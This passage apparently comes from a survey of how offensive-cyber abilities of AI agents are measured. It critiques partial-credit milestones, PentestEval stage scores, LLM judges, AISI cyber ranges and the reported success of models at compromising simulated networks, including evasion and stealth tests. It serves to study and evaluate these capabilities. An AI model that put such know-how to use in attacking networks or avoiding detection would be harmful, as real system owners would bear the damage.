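| Average progress on failed tasks | 39% | 53% |

The guided agent solved three times as many tasks as the other agent. If we count each solved task as 100% and each failed task at its progress rate, the guided agent averages about 83% and the other about 52%, which is a much smaller lead. Both comparisons are correct, but partial credit helps the weaker agent more because it has more failed tasks that can earn credit.

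The human guide gave the agent one sub-task at a time, read its report and chose the next. In one sample instruction, the guide told the agent that it had made a mistake with a particular program and should correct it. The scaffold cleared the agent's memory after every sub-task, which may also have helped, so the human's advice may not account for the whole gap of 43 percentage points.

Milestones are most useful for finding where an agent stalls. On the real vulnerabilities, the agent working alone found all 11 targets but identified the vulnerable application in only about six. It tended to rely on a network scanner's description of the services instead of examining them more closely. It chose a suitable attack for about five targets and configured it correctly for three, but solved only one task. With human help, the agent detected the flaw in all 11 targets, exploited nine and solved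 eight, running out of steps on the ninth. Much of the benefit of human help on these tasks therefore came from identifying the right weakness, which binary scores could not have shown.

### Multiplying the stages

The chance of completing an attack that has to go through a fixed series of stages is a product:

P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × ... × P(last stage, given all earlier stages)

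Each factor is a conditional probability, which means that it counts only the attacks that got as far as that stage. For the unaided agent on AutoPenBench's real vulnerabilities, the approximate counts above give:

11/11 × 6/11 × 5/6 × 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/11, or 9%

The formula also shows how much doing better at one stage would raise the agent's overall success rate. If the agent had identified the vulnerable application every time and the later factors had stayed the same, its success rate would have been 5/6 × 3/5 × 1/3, or 17%. But the later factors might have been lower, because the applications the agent missed may also be harder to attack.

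### Separate tests in PentestEval

PentestEval, which Yang and colleagues published in December 2025, tests each stage of an attack separately. It has 346 single-stage tasks, as well as end-to-end attacks on 12 web scenarios. Experts wrote the correct result of every stage, and the models received the experts' result from the previous stage as input.

PentestEval divides an attack into six stages but scores only five. The unscored stage is information collection, which follows a fixed procedure with standard tools. The table gives the average scores of nine models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1:

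| Stage | What the model has to do | Measure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness gathering | Search for weaknesses the target may have | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 |
| Weakness filtering | Remove weaknesses that do not apply | Overlap with the experts' selection | 0.55 |
| Attack decision-making | Rank weaknesses by their use for the next step | Agreement with the experts' ranking | 0.25 |
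| Exploit generation | Write an attack for a given weakness | Share of attacks that have the intended effect | 0.26 |
| Exploit revision | Repair attack code that does not run | Share that runs after up to five revisions | 0.60 |

Yang and colleagues give an overall mean of 0.41, although the five averages in the table have a mean of 0.39.

The overlap measure is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one. Suppose the experts list ten weaknesses, and a model finds all ten but adds ten irrelevant ones. It scores 0.5, even though its list contains everything an attacker needs. Another model that finds nine of the ten and adds nothing else scores 0.9, but its attack will fail if the missing weakness is the only way in.

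For decision-making, the original paper uses Spearman's rank correlation:

1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

Here N is the number of weaknesses and d is the difference between the model's rank and the experts' rank for each one. The result is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. A score of 0.25 means weak agreement with the experts, not a correct choice in one case out of four. A 2026 revision of the paper describes a different measure, which also reflects agreement on the top priorities, but reports the same average and the same scores for the models it discusses, so it is unclear which measure produced them.

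The revision adds a baseline that ranks the weaknesses by their published severity scores, without any language model. It scores 0.245, almost the same as the models' average. When the researchers told the models the correct goal of each step, the models' average rose to 0.50. Models apparently have trouble working out what an attack should achieve next, such as logging in before trying something that requires an account.

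The separate tests also revealed faults that developers could fix, which an end-to-end score of 31% would not show. About half of the filtering errors came from version ranges written with mathematical symbols, and the models understood these ranges better in plain words. Nearly half of the failed attack programs lacked required parameters, and about a third had lost special characters that the attack needed.

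### Why the stage scores do not multiply

If an attack's six stages were independent and each had a 41% chance of success, an agent would complete about 0.5% of its attacks (0.41⁶). All three automated systems in PentestEval's end-to-end tests did better. PentestAgent completed 3%, VulnBot completed 6%, and PentestGPT completed 31%, about 65 times the predicted rate.

The calculation is wrong partly because most of the stage scores are not probabilities. The score for exploit revision is a success rate, but it shouldn't be multiplied with the others either, because revision gives models a second chance to fix attacks that didn't run. On average, 69% of the generated attacks ran without syntax errors at the first attempt. If models repair 60% of the rest, about 88% will eventually run, whereas multiplying 0.69 by 0.60 gives only 41%. Neither figure measures how often attacks succeed, because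 an attack can run without errors and still fail.

The stages also depend on one another. Suppose half of all targets are easy and half are hard, and the agent completes each stage with probability 0.8 on an easy target and 0.02 on a hard one. The average for every stage is still 0.41. But the agent completes 0.8⁶, or 26%, of the attacks on easy targets and almost none of those on hard targets, so its overall success rate is 13% rather than the 0.5% that multiplying the averages gives. Nearly all the attacks that reach the later stages are on easy targets, so the agent's probability of completing a later stage once it has reached it is much higher than 0.41.

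PentestEval's results cluster in this way. Yang and colleagues built a simple GPT-4o pipeline that goes through the five scored stages in a fixed order. It succeeded in 11 of 36 runs, and nine of those successes came from three scenarios that it solved every time.

Agents can also recover from mistakes. If an agent has three independent attempts at a stage and notices each failure, a 41% chance of success per attempt gives it a 79% chance of passing the stage (1 − 0.59³). Six such stages give an end-to-end success rate of 25%. An agent may also find another route, like the agent that guessed a password in the invented attack.

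Other effects can make end-to-end success less likely than the product of the stage scores would imply. In a real attack, the agent has to continue from its own results, including any mistakes, instead of the experts' corrected results. The attacks in PentestEval also need two to five successive actions, so an agent may have to make several good decisions and write several working attacks. The product is therefore not a reliable minimum or maximum for end-to-end success.

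### Correcting one stage at a time

A more direct way to find the stage that limits an agent is to correct a stage and repeat the whole attack. Yang and colleagues did this with their pipeline in the 2026 revision. They first replaced its list of weaknesses with the experts' list, then its filtered selection as well, and finally its decisions about what to attack next.

| Stages corrected | Reported end-to-end success |
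|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Weakness gathering | 50% |
| Weakness gathering and filtering | 53% |
| Weakness gathering, filtering and decision-making | 67% |

Correcting the list of weaknesses added 19 percentage points, the largest single increase. Correcting the decisions added 14, although Yang and colleagues emphasise decision-making as a major bottleneck. The order of the corrections may affect both numbers, because they never corrected the decisions alone.

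The exact percentages are also doubtful. With the experts' list of weaknesses, the pipeline reportedly succeeded in all three runs of five scenarios and in some runs of another five. That makes at least 20 successes in 36 runs, or 56%, but the reported rate is 50%. The other two corrected versions have the same problem: their rates should be at least 58% and 72%, but the reported rates are 53% and 67%. Corrected inputs clearly helped whichever figures are used, but the size of each improvement is uncertain.

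The experiment is also good evidence against treating stage scores as probabilities. In the separate tests, 27% of GPT-4o's attack programs had the intended effect. If that were its chance of success at each action, even a two-action attack would succeed only 7% of the time. But the pipeline completed about two thirds of the attacks when the earlier stages were correct. The pipeline could revise attacks that failed, and the separate tests may have included weaknesses that were harder to exploit than those on the experts' route.

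GPT-4o is an old model, so these results don't show which stage limits agents in 2026. The method would work just as well with a newer model, as long as experts have written the correct results to insert.

### From finding a flaw to repairing it

The same reasoning applies to defensive work. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 920 real vulnerabilities in 139 open-source projects. An agent has to find a flaw, produce a proof of concept (an input that demonstrates the flaw) and write a patch. The researchers could make so many tasks because they used an automated process, with help from AI agents, to turn public vulnerability data into test environments.

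If the success rates of 7.6% for the whole task and 82.3% for the patch alone describe comparable agents, the product formula gives a rough idea of where they failed:

P(find and demonstrate) × P(repair, given find and demonstrate) = 7.6%

If agents could repair 82.3% of the flaws they had found and demonstrated themselves, they must have found and demonstrated about 9.2% of all flaws. If they could repair every flaw they had found and demonstrated, the figure would be 7.6%. The true figure should lie between these two, because the flaws agents find themselves are probably easier than average to repair. Nearly all the failures therefore occurred before the repair stage, and an agent with perfect repair skills would gain less than two percentage points.

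The 82.3% is more relevant to a company that already knows about a flaw, while the 7.6% is much closer to what a company would get from an agent searching its software unaided. Averaging the two would give a figure that doesn't describe either use.

### Cybench and human solving times

Researchers can also use the questions in Cybench's optional guided mode to give partial credit. Cybench wrote these questions in advance, whereas AutoPenBench's human guide could change the next sub-task after reading the agent's report.

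Cybench's other measure, the time the first human team took to solve a task (first-solve time), describes the task's difficulty, not an agent's progress on it. An agent that nearly solves a task with a first-solve time of ten hours still scores zero, but solving it would show more ability than solving a ten-minute task. First-solve time takes little work to collect because competitions already record when teams submit their answers. However, it also depends on how strong the teams were and when they began working on the task. A task that is hard for people may also be easy for a model, particularly if the model has read the solution.

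Gioacchini and colleagues criticise Cybench's tasks for being too much like games. The tasks often contain clues, usually have a single service to attack and rarely require the agent to intercept network traffic. Adding fixed questions and human solving times doesn't make the tasks more like a real penetration test in these respects.

By 2026, the benchmark appeared to have little room left to distinguish the best models. In an experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 of 23 medium-difficulty tasks with no sign of cheating. The 21 models given the same mild warning averaged 36%, so the tasks still separated strong models from weak ones. But a perfect model would have solved only three more tasks than Claude Opus 4.8, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The benchmark's harder tasks may still distinguish the best models.

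### When partial credit misleads

Partial credit can reverse the ranking of two models. In the five-run comparison of models on AutoPenBench's easiest access-control task, GPT-4-turbo succeeded twice and GPT-4o-mini never did. But GPT-4o-mini reached 55% of the milestones on average, while GPT-4-turbo averaged only 12% in its three failed runs. If each success counts as 100%, GPT-4-turbo's overall average is 47%, which ranks it below GPT-4o-mini.

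The higher score may still be right, because GPT-4o-mini failed because of its output format and might have succeeded with a different scaffold. The score is useful to a developer who can change the scaffold, but misleading to someone who wants to know which of the two agents works.

Early steps can also earn a lot of credit even though they pose little danger. In the same task, finding the machine and identifying its login service earns two of the eight milestones, or 25%. Network administrators routinely do both. On the access-control tasks it failed, the autonomous agent scored between 40% and 62%, mostly for getting into an ordinary account. In two of these tasks, it never noticed the flaw the task was meant to test. Testers could give more weight to the difficult stages, but they would have to decide how much more each one should count.

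The number of milestones in a task also affects how much each one counts towards the score. AutoPenBench's tasks have between three and 13 command milestones, so one milestone can be worth 33% of a task or 8%. A developer who divides reconnaissance into more steps makes it count for more, even though the attack hasn't changed. The same caution applies to step counts on cyber ranges.

Milestones are usually based on a particular route. Gioacchini and colleagues worded AutoPenBench's milestones broadly so that, for example, any method of obtaining a password would count. This allows for different tools, but an agent that reaches the flag without a password would still miss a milestone. In the benchmark's repeated runs, an agent appeared to exploit a badly configured job more often than it detected the fault. If those results are correct, a strict cascade, which credits a stage only if the agent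 passed every earlier one, would have rejected a genuine success.

Yang and colleagues tried to cover more routes by having three professional testers attack every scenario independently. A panel of five experts then checked and merged the solutions, settling conflicts by majority vote. The vote produces a clear answer key but may remove a route that works. The researchers report that none of the models they tested found a valid strategy outside the key, though stronger models might.

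This preparation takes a lot of work. A binary test needs only one flag per task, or 33 for AutoPenBench. To score stages, AutoPenBench also needed 243 command milestones, assigned to stages. PentestEval needed five experts to build the scenarios, solve them and agree on the results of every stage. This work is hard to repeat often, so a benchmark with detailed milestones is likely to go out of date before its makers can replace the tasks.

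### Language models as judges

A program can check a flag exactly, but it can't easily recognise every way of reaching a milestone. Gioacchini and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o as a judge. They gave it the agent's log and one command milestone at a time, and prompted it to identify the step, if any, at which the agent reached that milestone. People could correct the judge's mistakes afterwards.

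The researchers don't report how often the judge was wrong. One pass through the benchmark requires 243 judgements, so an error rate of 5% would produce about 12 mistakes before correction. The judge and the main agent both used GPT-4o, so the judge may overlook the same mistakes as the agent. These errors would affect the progress rates much more than the success rates, because success also depends on the flag.

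Judges matter even more when the question is how an agent behaved. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) tested whether agents could complete security tasks without exposing secrets, damaging data or attracting unnecessary attention. A fixed flag showed whether the agent had solved the task. Three language models then read the full log and decided by majority vote whether the agent had behaved carefully enough.

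The judges gave the same verdict on 677 of 770 logs, or 87.9%. Some agreement would occur by chance, so Dawson and Wood also report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On average, two judges agreed on about 92% of the logs. The reported kappa of 0.834 counts as "almost perfect" agreement on a common scale. It implies that two judges would have agreed on about 52% of the logs by chance, since (0.92 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) is about 0.83. According to Dawson and Wood, model judges reached moderate agreement in another test, where they judged whether agents had stayed within their authorised targets.

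High agreement shows that the judges were consistent, but all three could agree on a wrong verdict if they misapplied a rule in the same way. All three were also among the eight models that Dawson and Wood tested as agents. The judges weren't told which model had produced a log, but they could still overlook the same things that model did.

The judges still disagreed often enough to affect close rankings. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the task and satisfied the panel in 53.8% of its runs, compared with 52.5% for Kimi K3, which was also one of the judges. The panel split on 12.1% of all logs, so different judges could easily have put Kimi K3 ahead.

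Dawson and Wood leave comparing the panel with human experts to future work. Even a small comparison would help. If experts checked 100 randomly chosen logs and agreed with the panel on 90, the 95% confidence interval for agreement would be about 83% to 94%. The experts would need to judge the logs without seeing the panel's verdicts. Testers should also report agreement separately for each kind of milestone, because a judge that reliably recognises a successful login may be much worse at recognising a good decision.

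## Tests on simulated networks of many machines

In a cyber range, unlike in PentestEval's separate tests, nobody corrects the agent's results between stages, so if it overlooks a password on the first machine, it may be unable to get into the tenth. Ranges therefore come closer to showing whether an agent can sustain a long attack, but much of the evidence comes from a few networks.

The results have changed quickly. In December 2025, AISI reported that models still struggled with realistic attacks that require success at several stages, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Four months later, a model completed one of AISI's ranges from start to finish.

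### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

That range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it has about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections of the network. The attack has 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical machinery. In both ranges the agent starts with access to the network, so neither tests whether it can break in from outside.

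Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

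In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a later checkpoint (a newer version) of Mythos Preview. This checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The rise from the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint's three completions of The Last Ones to six could be chance, since the confidence intervals overlap widely. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the later checkpoint was stronger.

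### What an average of 16 steps can hide

AISI gives two headline numbers for The Last Ones: the average number of steps completed and the number of full completions. Three invented agents, each with four runs on a 32-step range, show why readers need both:

| Agent | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average steps | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 of 4 |
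| B | 32 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 2 of 4 |
| C | 4 | 12 | 20 | 28 | 16 | 0 of 4 |

Agent A stops at the same obstacle every time, perhaps because it lacks one skill. Agent B finishes whenever it gets started, so its failures may come from something trivial, such as a scaffold that crashes at the beginning. Agent C gets stuck in a different place each time. An attacker who can retry freely should prefer B, but the average doesn't show this. A count of full completions does, but it gives both A and C a zero, even though C once came within four steps of the end.

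The published figures for Mythos Preview allow a similar calculation. Its ten runs in April completed about 220 steps in total, including 96 in the three runs that completed every step. The other seven runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the average of 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison is slightly biased against Mythos Preview because it excludes that model's best runs but includes those of Opus 4.6. Still, much of Mythos Preview's six-step lead came from its three full completions.

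Steps also differ in how much work they take. Cooling Tower has less than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, yet it remained unsolved for longer. Under the product formula for stages, an agent needs an average success rate of 96% per step to complete 30% of its attempts at The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, but only 84% for Cooling Tower, which has seven. An agent that completes three steps of Cooling Tower and one that completes 14 steps of The Last Ones are both a little over 40% of the way through, but they aren't necessarily similarly capable.

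Other testers define steps differently. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* uses attack trees, which record what each step depends on and allow the attack to branch. An agent that takes a short branch may reach the goal sooner than one that takes a long branch, despite completing fewer steps.

Step counts also don't show why a model failed. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI points out that this pattern can't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to plan and keep going over a long attack. Testers could find out by giving the model the result of the step it failed and letting it continue, as Yang and colleagues did with their pipeline.

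### The effect of token budgets

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each run on its ranges, and this limit strongly affects the results. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their progress rose log-linearly with the amount of computation, which means that each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps. An invented model might follow this formula:

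steps = 4 + 6 × log₁₀(tokens / 1 million)

The model would complete 4 steps with 1 million tokens, 10 with 10 million and 16 with 100 million. Two testers, one stopping at 10 million tokens and the other at 100 million, would therefore report different results for the same model on the same network.

The researchers saw no plateau in performance at the budgets they tested, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens. AISI expects that a larger budget would have produced better results. Scores must eventually stop rising, because no model can complete more than 32 steps, but a score below that maximum may reflect the budget as much as the model.

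The averages at large budgets also rest on fewer runs for some models. AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 15 times each up to 10 million tokens, but only five times up to 100 million. This drop can distort a curve of average progress. If 15 runs average eight steps at 10 million tokens, and the five that continue happen to average ten at that point, the curve jumps by two steps even though no agent has completed another step. AISI marks the 10-million point on its graph, so readers can allow for this.

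The same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts on different models. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 at roughly half the price. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, but that would help only if some of those runs succeeded. Its average progress was below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comparing models at equal cost can therefore favour a different model than comparing them at equal tokens, and AISI's curves show only the comparison at equal tokens.

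### Cyber time horizons

AISI measures the pace of progress with a larger suite of shorter, self-contained hacking tasks, and assigns each one the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. From a model's success rates, AISI estimates the model's cyber time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. This is a stricter version of METR's measure, which uses 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

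AISI measures the trend by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would multiply the horizon by 2.8 in a year. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or a factor of 5.9 in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

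AISI nevertheless considered it too early to say whether these two models marked a new trend. Two models released at about the same time are consistent with either a single jump or a faster pace of improvement. For example, a model with a horizon four times as long as the 4.7-month doubling trend predicts would be two doublings, or 9.4 months, ahead of schedule. Later models would indicate a single jump if their horizons kept doubling every 4.7 months from that higher level, and a faster pace if they moved further ahead of the trend.

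Later models might not settle the question either, because the suite has too few tasks hard enough to make them fail. The longest task takes an expert an estimated 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 always completed five of them within the token limit, and the sixth whenever AISI removed the limit. An 80% horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, so it can't be measured for a model that almost never fails. The results can show that such a model's horizon is long, but they put almost no upper limit on it.

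AISI set the token limit partly because, without it, success rates were so high that horizons could not be calculated for the latest models. But recent models benefit more from large token budgets than older ones do, so a low limit may hide part of their improvement. *More compute, more capability*, a later AISI post, similarly reports that raising the limit changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

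Errors in the human times also affect the horizons, but they don't always change the trend. If experts need half as long as AISI assumes for every task, all horizons are twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time stays the same. If only the longest tasks have inflated times, the newest models look better than they are and the trend looks faster than it is. AISI has few human timings for the longest tasks.

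Two checks support the earlier estimate. Leaving out any one model from before Mythos Preview gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate does not depend on any one of those models. METR's data on software tasks, which cover a slightly different selection of models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. Neither check tests whether the estimates of how long humans take on the longest hacking tasks are right. The evidence for rapid growth is good, but the exact rate is much less certain.

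AISI did not use its ranges to estimate horizons because it had only two at the time. The curve therefore can't simply be extended to the 20 hours for The Last Ones. An agent could also use 40 times as many tokens on this range as on a short task.

### Zero Energy: a range without a planned route

After April 2026, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, uses Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions in company networks. It has three Active Directory "forests", or independent groups of accounts and machines, for the corporate, management and research divisions. According to Help Net Security, its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and endpoint protection (software that watches individual machines for signs of attack).

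The designers of The Last Ones built a chain of weaknesses into the network, so they can count how many steps an agent completes. Zero Energy has no planned route and no natural list of steps, so its main result is again binary.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem ended its twelfth, and counting that run as a failure gives a success rate of 92%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is about 76% to 100%, so these results are far more consistent than the earlier ones on The Last Ones.

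The two successful models differed in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Some headlines gave the fastest time, but a typical run took about three times as long.

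AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The failure of this prediction is evidence of fast progress, but an error in the router's configuration may have contributed to it. The error let models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. All the runs shared this error, so repeating them 23 times gives a precise success rate only for the faulty network, not for the one AISI meant to build.

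This also limits AISI's description of the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The description is reasonable as a statement about elicitation, but it doesn't imply that the models would have succeeded as often from the intended starting position. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test one starting position inside the network and one outside, which should show how much the error mattered.

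Irregular, another evaluator, found that GPT-6 Astra's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", whereas AISI describes Zero Energy as a hardened network. Irregular's and AISI's results can both be correct, because the two organisations used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed technical threshold. A network can have strong protection on most machines and still be open to attack through the connections between them.

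### Ranges with and without defenders

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders or defensive software, and there is no penalty for setting off alerts. Even a small risk of detection at each step would add up over such a long attack. If each step carried an independent 2% risk, an agent that made no other mistakes would complete all 32 steps undetected only 52% of the time.

Zero Energy's endpoint protection works automatically, but no security team, human or AI, responds to its alerts. AISI also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. Other simplifications make attacks harder. The network has no real users who might make mistakes, and none of the old, neglected systems that companies accumulate. The National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network may be more secure than many real company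 networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

A model may get better at attacking without getting better at avoiding detection. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run, but on Irregular's short evasion challenges they scored 52% and 51%. GPT-6 Astra might therefore lose some of its advantage against a watchful security team.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that testers include active defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes one way to do this. An AI attacker receives an entry point and objectives, first in an ordinary range and then in one where AI defenders can change the network during the attack. Comparing the attacker's performance in the two versions isolates the effect of the defenders within a study. However, including defenders also makes different studies harder to compare,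 because an attacker that beats a weak defender may lose to a strong one.

### Incalmo, PACEbench and an Active Directory laboratory

Incalmo's results look even better than those of Mythos Preview. Incalmo's developers tested it on MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks, and reported that it succeeded on 37, while the strongest single-agent baseline succeeded on three. A difference this large on the same 40 networks is very unlikely to be due to chance.

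In Incalmo, the model chooses broad actions, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and specialised software turns them into working commands. This removes many of the small errors that stop other agents. The 37 successes measure the model and this software together, whereas AISI used a simple scaffold, so they do not show that Incalmo's model is better at hacking than Mythos Preview. The MHBench results are good evidence that support software can greatly improve an agent's performance, but a poor basis for comparing models with those tested on The Last Ones.

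PACEbench's zeros on tasks behind a web firewall are weak evidence against this conclusion. Such a firewall is meant to keep attackers out, whereas AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has gained access, so a model could complete The Last Ones and still score zero on these tasks. The PACEbench agents also used older models than those that solved Zero Energy, so their zeros are not a reliable guide to what the newest models can do against a firewall.

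The third study, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025), tested an agent in Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a public training laboratory that runs an Active Directory network on virtual machines. GOAD has five Windows servers in three domains, and programs imitate the activity of ordinary users. It is more realistic than an isolated puzzle, but no company was using it, and its weaknesses are deliberate. The survey by He and colleagues wrongly lists the study among tests on live targets, perhaps because the paper calls GOAD a "real-life" testbed.

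The agent used OpenAI's o1 to plan the attack and GPT-4o to carry it out. It captured one to three user accounts in each of six two-hour runs, and five different accounts overall, even though 35.9% of its commands were invalid. Experts also counted an average of 6.5 leads per run, which are promising weaknesses that the agent had noted but not yet exploited.

Happe and Cito stopped after six runs because two in a row had produced no new accounts or leads, which they took to mean that the results had converged. Two runs are too few to show this. If an agent finds a particular route in 10% of runs, two runs will both miss it 81% of the time, and six will all miss it 53% of the time.

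The reported cost of a captured account also depends on how it is calculated. Happe and Cito give $17.47, which is the average of the six runs' costs per account. The runs cost $138.93 in total and captured accounts 11 times, so the cost per capture was $12.63. Because the agent captured some accounts in more than one run, the cost per different account was $27.79. This last figure is the most relevant to a company that wants to find as many weak accounts as possible.

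### Why the results do not form a ranking

The table compares three of the networks:

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | GOAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | About 20 machines in four subnets | Three separate forests | Five servers in three domains |
| Start | Access to the network | Access to the network, and more internal access than planned | Access to the network and a list of possible user names |
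| Route | 32 planned steps | No planned route | Many possible routes |
| Main measure | Steps and full completions | Control of the research systems | Captured accounts and leads |
| Tokens per run | Up to 100 million | 73.1 million (median for GPT-6.2 Astra) | About 1.3 million (average) |

The same behaviour could be scored differently in the two tests. An agent that captured one account in GOAD counted as productive, but one that did so in The Last Ones and then stopped would have failed to complete the range, with credit for the steps before that point.

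The token budgets differ even more. An average GOAD run used about 1.3 million tokens, while the limit on The Last Ones was 100 million. Happe and Cito also gave their agent advice on avoiding common errors with particular tools, and told it to avoid slow scanning software. We can't tell from its GOAD score how far it would have got on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens and no such advice.

Even tests with similar names can differ greatly in difficulty. On Irregular's short challenges in "Network Attack Simulation", GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, close to GPT-6 Astra's 100%. But Sol never solved Zero Energy, while Astra succeeded in every completed run.

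### The problem of having few networks

As with Erdem's single server, repeating an attack doesn't make up for testing on few networks. Suppose an agent reliably solves half of all company networks and always fails on the rest. On two randomly chosen networks, it has a 25% chance of solving both and a 25% chance of solving neither. Even if testers repeated each attack 100 times, they would still report a success rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. On 40 randomly chosen networks, the agent's score would usually fall between 35% and 65%.

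In its comparison of open and closed models, AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the best closed models on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on The Last Ones. It treated the larger gap as weaker evidence because AISI had far fewer ranges than short tasks.

Limited time makes the shortage worse, because the institute often has only a short period to test a model before release, as one of its members explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Earlier runs can also affect later ones. RAND observed one model use the progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved it time and money. On a range, such leftover progress would raise the second model's score.

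Automation could provide many more networks. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that combines isolated vulnerable programs into networks and checks each network by running a complete attack on it. The researchers used it to make RangeBench, which has 1,148 networks. Among the runs that got past the first vulnerability, between 24.5% and 47.0% failed to complete the rest of the attack. This failure rate is a useful measure of persistence because it excludes runs that never got in, but for the same reason it can't replace the overall success rate. An agent that gets past the first vulnerability only on the easiest networks may look more persistent than one that also gets into hard ones.

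The 1,148 ranges contain 287 different attack chains, so each chain appears four times on average. Results on ranges that share a chain are likely to be similar, so a confidence interval that treats all 1,148 as independent would be too narrow. The ranges may also favour current agents. RangeFactory bases the connections between vulnerabilities on attacks that agents have carried out, so weaknesses that no agent can yet exploit may be missing from the ranges.

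## Training experiments and the shortage of data

A simulated network that a program can build, check and reset is as useful for training an agent as for testing one. Such networks are rare, and so are detailed records of experts attacking them. This shortage makes agents harder to build and test scores harder to interpret, since a model may fail a task only because nobody has trained it on anything similar.

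### What is missing

Writeups are plentiful, but they mostly describe the route that worked. Suppose an expert spends an hour guessing passwords and two hours on a flaw that turns out to have been fixed, then gets in within ten minutes through a forgotten backup file. The writeup will probably concentrate on the backup file. A model trained on it gets an example of the right choice, but not of how the expert recognised that the other two attacks were hopeless. He et al. point out that writeups contain too many successes relative to failures, and they consider creating realistic records of failure an unsolved problem.

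Records of attacks across several machines are even scarcer. Most writeups cover a single isolated target, and agents can't supply many examples because they seldom complete long attacks.

Professional testers produce such records in their daily work, but their clients have good reasons to keep them private. A full record would show outsiders how a client's machines are connected and which weaknesses the testers found, some of which may stay unrepaired for months. It might also contain passwords and customers' data. Agents could collect new records by testing companies' systems, but He and colleagues list privacy, legal uncertainty and unclear responsibility for damage among the barriers to using agents on live systems.

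The third shortage is of targets that researchers can attack repeatedly. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, explain that CTF organisers usually run their targets only briefly and do little maintenance afterwards. Even if they publish the task files, researchers can't record an agent's attack without a working target. Training data for programming agents is easier to collect, because public code comes with a history of reported faults and their repairs. The CTF benchmarks InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench provide no separate tasks for training.

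### Simulated attacks based on writeups

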